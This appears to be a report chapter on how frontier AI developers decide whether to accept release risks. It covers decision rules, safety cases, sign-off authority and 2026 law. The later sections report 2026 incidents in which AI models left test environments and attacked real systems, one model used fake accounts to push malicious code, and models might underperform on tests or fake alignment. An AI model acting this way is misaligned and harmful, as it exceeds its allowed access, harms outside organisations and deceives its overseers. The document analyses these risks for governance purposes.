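A developer that minimises regret can also use the test, which had no value under maximin. If it sells general access after a clean result and holds back after an alarm, its average regret is £30 million if the capability is absent and £19 million if it is present. This plan lowers its largest regret from £80 million to £30 million, so the developer adopts it. The rule may not always respond to evidence this well. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, reports that Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw Savage had found in maximin.

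Planners use minimax regret for flood defences and energy networks. Anderson and Zachary give two reasons for its appeal. It guards against bad outcomes without giving undue weight to a disaster that the decision can't affect. It also offers public bodies a clear procedure that needs no probabilities, which helps them avoid suspicions of favouritism when large contracts are at stake.

The main objection to minimising the largest regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose an enthusiast at the company proposes a fifth option, letting the model run power stations directly. He claims it would gain £2 billion if the capability is absent and lose £10 billion if it is present. Everyone rejects the idea, but it raises the best result in the "absent" column from £120 million to £2,000 million. The largest regret is now £2,000 million for holding back, £1,960 million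 for vetted access and £1,900 million for general access, so under this rule the developer should choose general access. Anderson and Zachary warn that interested parties can use this feature to manipulate the decision.

Savage knew of the problem and compared it to a customer changing his order from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. He replied that nobody claims the rule selects the best option, and defended it as a rule of thumb for cases where people can't work out which option is best. This is reasonable for a statistician planning an experiment, but a developer with money at stake in the result needs more protection. At a minimum, somebody independent of the launch should control the list of options.

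Savage also used the rule for groups whose members agree on values but not on probabilities, which is one form of deep uncertainty. Each member estimates how far each option falls short of the one they think best. The group then chooses the option whose largest estimated shortfall is smallest. Suppose three experts put p at 0.1, 2 and 20 per cent. The largest shortfall is £110 million for holding back, £70 million for vetted access, £328 million for general access and £1,908 million for open weights, so the group chooses vetted access.

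Without the third expert, the group would have chosen general access, with a shortfall of only £12 million. The number of colleagues who share the first two experts' view makes no difference. Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" for this reason and noted that members might lie about their probabilities to sway the result. When a catastrophe is possible, it may be acceptable to give the most worried expert some extra weight, but then the decision depends largely on which experts are chosen.

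Minimax regret also depends on the scenarios. If the developer had entered a loss of £50 million instead of £1,900 million for general access, general access would have had the smallest maximum regret. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up choosing a few scenarios in a similarly arbitrary way.

### Info-gap robustness

A developer that distrusts its estimate of p can ask how wrong the estimate could be before an option stopped being good enough. This is the idea behind info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. The user supplies a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then widens the range around the estimate until the option could fail. The robustness of an option is the widest range it survives:

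robustness = the largest α for which the payoff is acceptable at every p within α of the estimate

If the developer estimates p at 0.5 per cent and requires an average payoff of at least £30 million, holding back never meets the requirement.

| Option | Highest p at which the average payoff is at least 30 | Robustness around an estimate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 16.7% | 16.2 points |
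| General access | 3.5% | 3.0 points |
| Open weights | 0.9% | 0.4 points |

The developer chooses vetted access. If its estimate were right, general access would be worth £90 million on average and vetted access just under £40 million, so it gives up about £50 million in exchange for a much larger margin for error.

The choice depends heavily on the required payoff. If the developer requires only an average payoff of at least zero, holding back is the most robust option because it meets the requirement at every probability. If the developer requires between about £38 million and £90 million, general access is the most robust, and above £90 million no option meets the requirement even if the estimate is right. A company that insists on a higher return may therefore choose a more dangerous release. A developer could limit this effect by basing the requirement on what the public can tolerate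 rather than on a sales target.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the method's most persistent critic, proved in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that the info-gap model is a special case of maximin, in which the decision maker chooses an option and a range together and then faces the worst value within that range. A later paper, *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, also equates the info-gap model with the "radius of stability", an established measure of how far a system's parameters can move before the system fails.

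Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that one can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable range. He replies that the two methods start from different information, since maximin requires knowing how bad things could get, while info-gap requires knowing only what result is acceptable. Even people who agree on the range can choose differently under the two methods. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) supports a middle position. It gives conditions under which info-gap leads to the same choice as a form of maximin that uses a set of probabilities, and also finds robustness curves useful for showing the trade-off between uncertainty and cost.

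The other objection is more serious for AI. Sniedovich argues that under severe uncertainty the estimate is probably poor, so it makes little sense to examine only the values near it. He shows that the result stays the same however far the possible values extend beyond those examined. In the example, vetted access has a ceiling of 16.7 per cent whether the highest plausible probability is 20 per cent or 90 per cent.

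Ben-Haim answers that the method does not assume the estimate is correct and that the range can keep widening without limit. He adds that people still have to judge how much robustness is enough. But judging that requires some view of which probabilities are plausible, and the method was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

In the example, each option fails at a fixed value of p, so the estimate doesn't affect the ranking as long as all three options meet the requirement at that estimate. When several quantities are uncertain, the estimates can change the ranking. In one of Sniedovich's investment problems, changing the estimated returns on two assets from 16 and 14 to 20 and 20 moves the recommended split from 60:40 to 50:50. A real release involves uncertainty about the capability, the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards. The ceilings are still worth publishing,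 because an outsider who thinks 20 per cent is plausible can see that no option meets the requirement at that value.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a broader procedure, called robust decision making, that also avoids relying on a single forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says its aim is "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". Analysts use a computer to test each strategy against many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to design a better one.

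*Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application by Robalino and Lempert to climate policy. They compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a mixture of both in 1,611 futures, all consistent with the available data and theory, then mapped the conditions under which each policy did best. The mixture was preferable when there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that technology markets work differently from the textbook account.

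As a small example, suppose the developer considers four values of p (0.1, 1, 5 and 20 per cent) and three levels of harm (a tenth of the harm assumed so far, the same amount, and ten times as much). Combining them gives 12 futures, and the developer can then count those in which each option does well enough.

| Option | Futures with an average payoff of at least 30 | Futures with a regret of at most 45 |
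|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 5 |
| Vetted access | 9 | 7 |
| General access | 7 | 8 |
| Open weights | 4 | 4 |

Vetted access is satisfactory in the most futures if the developer judges options by their payoffs, but general access is if it judges them by regret. The counts also do not measure how badly an option fails. In the worst of the 12 futures, vetted access loses £80 million and general access loses £3.9 billion.

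Mogensen and Thorstad raise the objection that counting futures may bring probabilities back in by treating every future as equally likely, though they think proponents may be able to answer it. They also ask why a decision maker should settle for a "satisfactory" option instead of looking for the best robust one. Their suggested answer draws on approval voting, in which voters may approve of as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Each future counts as a voter, and an option gets its approval by doing well enough in that future. The winner is the option that does well enough in the most futures, even if another does much better in a few.

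Lempert and colleagues reply instead that the procedure presents a few important trade-offs for people to weigh, rather than determining the best strategy. This seems the better way to use it for AI. The developer in the example would learn that general access falls short of £30 million once the probability, multiplied by the ratio of the harm's severity to the severity originally assumed, exceeds 3.5 per cent. It could then look for evidence on that figure, or redesign the release so that the figure matters less.

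### Precaution against catastrophe

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. He instead defended a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle", under which maximin may be appropriate for potentially catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign a probability.

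A developer can apply this by excluding every option that could credibly lead to a catastrophe and choosing among the rest by some other rule. If it sets the limit at a loss of £1 billion, it excludes general access and open weights. Between the remaining two options, minimax regret favours vetted access, as does expected value unless p is above 67 per cent. The developer avoids maximin's excessive caution over small losses but still protects itself firmly against very large ones.

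Sunstein's own criticism can return in a narrower form. If the model could also prevent a major attack that someone else is planning, holding it back may also be catastrophic, and the rule then excludes every option. The developer would have to compare the catastrophes. Sunstein's approach allows for this, since it requires considering the dangers on all sides, but having to make the comparison makes the rule less decisive than it first appears.

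The limit is somewhat arbitrary, since general access would stay on the list if the limit were £2 billion. People must also decide which scenarios are credible, as they must under HSE's practice of assuming that a poorly understood danger is real. Still, they may find it easier to agree that an attack could plausibly cause more than £1 billion of harm than to agree whether its probability is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent.

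### When a reversible first step buys information

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer makes a single choice and keeps to it. A developer that can take a limited step, watch what happens and change course has better options. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in 1974 for land that development would permanently alter. They showed that when better information is expected, keeping the land intact has additional value because its owner can still act on what they learn.

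*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that waits can see how the technology develops before paying for it, but learns nothing about how it would use the technology itself. It can learn this from a pilot project, which costs some money but leaves the larger decision open. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces a similar choice. Holding the model back preserves every option but produces no evidence about how people outside the company would use it.

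Suppose the developer in the example gives vetted customers access for the first quarter of the model's commercial life. It then withdraws the model if it has seen any sign of the capability, and otherwise moves to general access for the other three quarters. Assume benefits and harms accrue evenly over time. If the capability is absent, the plan is worth 10 + 75 = £85 million. If it is present, the plan's value depends on how likely the first stage is to reveal it.

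| Chance that the first stage reveals the capability | Average payoff if present | Largest regret | Highest p at which the average payoff is at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −5 | 35 | 61% |
| 95% | −76 | 76 | 34% |
| 50% | −718 | 718 | 6.9% |
| 0% | −1,430 | 1,430 | 3.6% |

If the first stage always reveals the capability, the staged plan beats permanent vetted access in both columns of the original table. Under minimax regret, the developer should prefer it to vetted access only if the chance of detection is at least about 95 per cent. If the first stage reveals nothing, the plan is a quarter of vetted access followed by three quarters of general access. Its average payoff then lies between theirs, so it cannot beat both.

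A staged release can fail to reveal whether a model has a dangerous capability. An intruder who used the model to enter a power company's network could stay hidden for the whole trial, and the developer would see the same record as if the model lacked the capability. Harm may also come after the trial. A criminal group may need a year to turn the model's help into an attack, so three months without an incident are weak evidence of safety. Vetted customers are also chosen because they are unlikely to attempt the misuse the developer is worried about, so their good behaviour is mostly a result of the vetting and is weak evidence that the model is safe.

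Detection has no value if the developer can no longer act on it. If thieves copied the model during the first stage and it then spread as widely as under general access, the developer would get roughly the result in the bottom row even if its monitoring worked perfectly. The same applies once the developer has published the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that developers begin with hosted access, where they can update or shut down every copy, and release weights only when they are confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Before each step, developers should gather the evidence that could persuade them not to take it, and they need the most evidence before a step they cannot reverse.

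Gradual access can be worthwhile even when developers learn nothing from it, because it gives defenders time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) comes closest to applying formal decision theory to an actual AI release. It models a contest between an attacker and a defender, and compares a public release with a "pre-release", in which the defender gets the new model while the attacker still has the previous one. Across five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it finds that the benefit of a pre-release depends on how much the new model improves on the previous one, not on how capable it is overall. If so, a pre-release may be needed when ability jumps suddenly, but not for a very capable model that barely improves on its predecessor.

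*The Oracle's Gambit* deals with uncertainty by drawing 150 sets of inputs for each step from one model to the next and reporting the share of sets in which a pre-release is best. This is a sensible check on how fragile the result is, but the share depends on the distributions behind the draws, so the method still relies on probabilities. No published study appears to apply minimax regret, info-gap or robust decision making to the release of a frontier model.

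### Declaring the rule

In the example, each of the four options is the right choice under some respectable rule.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | Vetted access |
| Exclude losses above £1 billion, then minimax regret | Vetted access |
| Info-gap, at least £30 million required | Vetted access |
| Info-gap, at least £50 million required | General access |
| Most futures with a regret of at most £45 million | General access |
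| Expected value, with p at 1% | General access |
| Expected value, with p at 0.1% | Open weights |

A developer that wants to publish its model's weights can therefore find a rule that permits it, and a cautious board can find one that justifies withholding them, without either misstating a fact. A rule chosen after seeing the options restrains people no more than a risk limit chosen after seeing the test results. The choice of rule is part of the acceptance criterion, so the developer has to declare it beforehand along with the rest.

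The developer has to specify more than the rule, because most of the rules have settings that can reverse the result. It also has to fix the list of options, the scenarios, the minimum acceptable payoff, the size of loss that counts as a catastrophe, and whose gains and losses to include. If the developer in the example counted only its own losses and could lose no more than £50 million before going bankrupt, general access and open weights would tie for the smallest maximum regret.

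A usable declaration could be short. The developer might commit to excluding any option with a credible route to £1 billion of harm, choosing among the rest by minimax regret, and widening access only if the previous stage had at least a 95 per cent chance of revealing the danger. Each of these terms is specific enough for people to challenge. OpenAI's framework instead leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment", which is compatible with every row of the table.

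Such a declaration can't cover a capability that nobody has imagined, because the developer can't enter payoffs for it. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that options which do acceptably in all known scenarios are more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones, but they are not sure they endorse it. The argument is plausible for vetted access, because having fewer users and being able to withdraw the model would limit many kinds of harm. It is much weaker for an option that looks robust only because the developer has a specific safeguard against each danger on its list.

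## Who may accept the risk and what they must put on record

A developer that has declared its rule for accepting risk still needs someone to decide whether a particular release meets it. That person needs the power to refuse the release, and should record what they knew at the time for others to see. Older industries reserve decisions about the largest risks for their most senior officials, and some also consult the people who will be in danger.

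### How authority rises with the risk

Under the US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E (2012), engineers grade each hazard by its severity and by its probability over the system's life. The two grades give a risk level, and the department's procurement policy determines which office may accept a risk at that level. The probabilities in the table follow an example scale in the standard.

| Risk level | Example | Who may accept it |
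|---|---|---|
| High | A fatal accident with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 | The component acquisition executive, the top procurement official of a military service |
| Serious | A fatal accident with a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium | A fatal accident with a probability below 1 in a million | The programme manager |
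| Low | A minor injury with a probability below 1 in 100 | The programme manager |

A programme manager has the strongest reason to call a risk acceptable, because they have a budget and a delivery date to meet. Under the policy, managers may accept smaller risks, but larger ones must go to people responsible for many programmes. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

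Engineers can rarely estimate the probability that software will fail, so the standard requires them to grade it by how much control it has over a hazard and how severe the harm could be. The grade determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. If a team leaves out this work for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a case for the most senior office, which alone can accept a high risk.

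An AI developer could copy this rule. If its tests couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, the release would go to the board as a high risk, and no manager could keep the decision from the board by calling the result inconclusive. The developer would need to extend the severity scale, though, because the worst category begins at a single death. A hazard that could kill one person therefore needs the same signature as an equally probable hazard that could kill a million.

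Under NASA's governance policy, a programme manager may formally accept a risk to human safety only if the safety organisation and an independent technical authority, which judges the technical merits, both agree. The people who will take the risk, such as astronauts, must also formally consent, in person or through an official spokesperson. NASA set up its technical authorities after investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended taking away the shuttle programme's power to waive technical requirements.

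### Who signs at the AI developers

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the safety policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect a majority of its directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

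The level of approval required therefore depends on the kind of argument used to justify the release, whereas in the military scheme it rises with the size of the risk. Anthropic could release a model with a high absolute risk with two signatures if it justified the release solely by the model's benefits. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether marginal risk played a "major role". A second trigger for higher approval, based on the level of risk, would close this gap.

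At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, and the board can reverse it. According to OpenAI's governance framework, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for the purposes of European law. These roles may change because OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's written justification includes lapse conditions that a later reader can check.

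Google DeepMind has been less specific. Under its 2025 framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Google listed three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so an outsider couldn't tell which of them would decide or who would answer for a mistake.

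At Anthropic and OpenAI, the person who normally decides is also responsible for the company's revenue. Unlike the Pentagon and NASA, none of the three developers asks for agreement from anyone who represents the people exposed to the risk.

### Safety cases as the form of the record

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other dangerous industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It used "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. A safety case can't establish how much risk is acceptable, so it needs an acceptance criterion from somewhere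 else.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. In an example sketched by Feakins and colleagues, the top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events below it are that the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Each branch covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and ends in references to test results and other data. A reviewer can follow any branch down and check whether the evidence supports the claim above it.

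The tree supports the claim at the top only if its branches cover every route to catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues meant theirs as an illustration, but a tree with 20 hazardous events would have the same problem. Readers would probably miss what it left out, as they did with fault trees. An author can at least show the gap by marking a claim with a hollow diamond, which means that nobody has yet supported it. A developer could add the claim "no other ability of this model could cause a catastrophe" and leave the diamond on it permanently.

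The developer could then make the weaker claim that it would probably notice and stop an unlisted danger before the harm grew very large. It can support this claim with evidence about the number of users, the monitoring and the time needed to withdraw the model. It can provide this evidence without naming the dangerous ability, although monitoring works best for misuse that people know how to recognise.

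Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI depart from established practice in several ways. Besides leaving the argument until the model is finished, some researchers split it into separate cases, such as one for pretraining, which makes it harder to see how decisions at one stage affect another. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Another proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, although the method is meant to give firms flexibility.

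The missing argument is the most serious of these departures when capabilities are unknown. An author who concludes "no risk" directly from 300 failed attacks leaves out every assumption about elicitation, underperformance and later tools. The complaint about separate cases is weaker. A developer must decide whether to continue training before it knows how it will deploy the model, so it needs some kind of case then, and it can reuse the same document later.

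The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for cases that don't.

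The best-known example of paper safety is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed the danger and was full of errors. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and had let its customer believe that the work was complete. An independent adviser was supposed to check the work but didn't do so properly. Almost everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A safety case therefore has to put unresolved hazards where the person signing will see them.

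### Dissent and outside review

OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026 and described in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), include some protection against one-sided arguments. Before a frontier training run, the team must prepare a safety case that covers alignment training, the isolation of the model, and real-time monitoring. Someone who did not help write the safety case then looks for holes in its argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond.

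The case next goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a research head or vice-president, each of whom can veto the run. Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing it. A majority vote would stop the run half the time, but individual vetoes would stop it 87.5 per cent of the time. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound runs, vetoes would stop 14 per cent of them, compared with less than 1 per cent under majority voting. The extra false alarms seem acceptable when a mistake could be catastrophic and a false alarm causes some delay.

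The advantage shrinks if all the reviewers rely on the same document, because they will tend to miss the same flaws. The dissent report helps here only if its author has enough time, access and job security to disagree. Under the guidelines, auditors must also get enough access to check the safety case, and the leader in charge of the run is accountable for both the case and any incident. If an urgent safety alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the case must trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

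OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. The company was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. They cover training, so they don't specify who may sign off on a release.

Rules about dissent work only if employees trust them. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the company's norms for working with outsiders, and that the abrupt dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute and can't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Even so, if employees believe that raising concerns could get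 them dismissed, a blank dissent section in an acceptance record is weak evidence that nobody disagreed.

The independence of internal assessors is also in dispute. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The EU's code of practice could make such changes easier to judge. It requires developers to allocate responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. If a company reorganised its safety staff, outsiders could ask who now provides assurance.

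Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. The company has committed not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

Anthropic's outside review comes rather late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to publish their comments, by which time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic hopes to complete the review before the board considers the report, and may later require this. For now, it guarantees a full review only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can also ask for one at any time. The rules on conflicts of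 interest are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers can't have close personal relationships there, and the Trust must approve the choice of organisation.

OpenAI began bringing outside assessors into the company in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The first are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and the arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Assessors who work on site can see how a safety case was developed as well as the finished document. But their role is advisory, and neither company gives an outside reviewer a veto over a release.

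### A model acceptance record

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and the person who signs may read only the summary. The acceptance record should therefore be short and point to the safety case for details. The table shows how a developer might fill one in for the model from the previous section, which it suspects can attack industrial control systems.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version and scope | Version 3.1, hosted on the developer's own computers, for up to 500 vetted customers. No fine-tuning. Wider access needs a new record. |
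| Criterion | Fixed before the final training run: exclude any option with a credible route to £1 billion of harm, then choose by minimax regret. |
| Evidence | No successes against 300 different targets, so a success rate below 1% at 95% confidence with the tools used. An outside team also failed in six weeks. The request filter stopped 1,940 of 2,000 attempts at misuse. |
| What could not be ruled out | Successful attacks with better tools. Deliberate underperformance in the tests. Dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test. |
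| Dissent | The head of red teaming puts the probability of the capability at 20% and wants no more than 50 customers. The chief executive's reply follows. |
| Signatory | The chief executive accepts the risk. The head of safety concurs. The board approves, because the tests left a severe harm open. |
| Expiry | Six months after signature, or the release of version 3.2 if that comes first. |
| Triggers for an earlier review | A confirmed attack that used the model, a new tool that doubles its test scores, theft of the weights, or a filter that stops fewer than 95% of attempts. |

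Recording the scope of the decision prevents anyone from treating an acceptance of risk for 500 customers as an acceptance for 5 million. Recording the date of the acceptance criterion shows whether the developer chose it before seeing the test results. Raw counts are more useful than a phrase such as "robust safeguards". If the record shows that the safeguards blocked 1,940 of 2,000 attempts, a reader can work out that 60 got through and ask what those 60 could have done.

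When dissent is recorded as a number, others can check whether it would change the decision. With the payoffs used earlier, vetted access is still worth £28 million on average if the head of red teaming's 20 per cent estimate is right, so the objection doesn't overturn this decision. General access would lose £300 million on average at the same probability, so anyone who later proposes wider access would have to answer the objection first.

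The entry for untested abilities has to be vague, but it stops the signatory from claiming later that the list was complete. A developer might want to keep parts of the record secret, such as which attacks got past the filter. It could publish the rest and state what kind of information it removed, as Anthropic does with its risk reports.

### What American law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risk, how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.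 The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's governance framework mentions only deaths alongside the figure of 50. The word "foreseeable" excludes most harm from abilities nobody has imagined.

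HSE's limit for major accidents uses almost the same number of deaths but adds a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose one developer's model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing such an accident, and another's has a 1 in a million chance. The first risk is 50 times HSE's limit and the second is 1/200 of it. SB 53 sets no such limit, so both developers can release their models if they describe the risk honestly, follow their own frameworks and file their reports.

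New York came closer to limiting the risk itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is imprecise, but a court could have applied it to a developer's decision to accept a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

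The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't state how much risk is too much, and it leaves officials to propose a permanent system of oversight. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

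### Whether a company may accept risk for the public

A company can accept a risk to its own money. Customers can accept some risks by using a product, if they know about them. People who never use the product have not agreed to any of its risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had chosen to run the test with reduced safeguards, and Hugging Face bore part of the risk.

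NASA's rule that people must consent to the risks they bear is hard to apply to AI. A few astronauts can study a spacecraft and refuse to fly, but a frontier model may endanger people all over the world. If all of them had to consent, one person could block any release, and the same requirement would rule out driving. Societies often let people impose risks on others without individual consent, and a company could argue that AI is no different.

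This argument leaves out the limits that public authorities set on such risks. Drivers need licences, and carmakers must meet safety standards. For commercial rocket launches, American regulators limit the expected number of casualties among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch. At HSE's limit, an accident that kills 50 people implies 1 expected death in 100 years, which is 100 times the launch figure if one year is compared with one launch. Governments evidently tolerate different amounts of risk from different activities, but in each case someone other than the operator set the limit.

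The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) likewise concludes that decisions about which AI risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October, then questioned representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind. It published its report on 18 November.

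The report identifies ten gaps in British arrangements, beginning with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The government also has no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims and no power to halt a deployment. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, but it isn't a regulator and can't impose its assessment when a developer disagrees. The committee recommends, among other measures, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

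Developers can reasonably object that officials know less about the models than they do. This justifies leaving the measurements to developers, under independent checks, but not letting them choose the limit on acceptable risk. How many deaths a country should risk for a given benefit is a political question, and knowing how to train a model gives nobody special authority to answer it. OpenAI itself now urges governments to establish democratic governance of frontier AI and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

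A government can approve a risk that the public hasn't consented to. Ministers may accept too much risk because they want the investment, and a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. But voters can remove a government and courts can review its decisions, while people outside a company have no comparable power over its chief executive. Until a government sets a limit, a developer that goes ahead is imposing the risk on the public, and it should state this in its acceptance record instead of implying that the public has agreed.

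National approval also applies only within that country. The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction, and that open-weight models are hard to control once released. If one country allows a developer to publish a model's weights, people in every other country share the risk. The committee has therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.

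## Two acceptance decisions made in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published enough about a decision to accept risk for outsiders to follow most of the reasoning. Anthropic concluded in August that its models, including one it keeps for its own use, posed a low risk of catastrophe. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after finding that the model could break into well-defended systems unaided. The two decisions can be compared on five points: what the criterion was, what the company could not rule out, what its argument mainly relied on, who decided, and what would reverse the decision.

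### The security incidents behind both decisions

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face on their own, according to Fortune (2026). The news prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet.

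The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch from sessions that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found that batch in August, and it contained a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

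The incidents show that models would attack real systems to complete a task, and that a developer could overlook this for months. Because testers had switched off or reduced the models' cyber safeguards in all of these tests, the incidents are not evidence that the safeguards on released models fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

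### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, and it was still the company's latest in early December. The report covers models up to 15 July and assesses risks from misalignment, automated research, and known and new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The strongest models it covers are Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable "Model 2", which Anthropic doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

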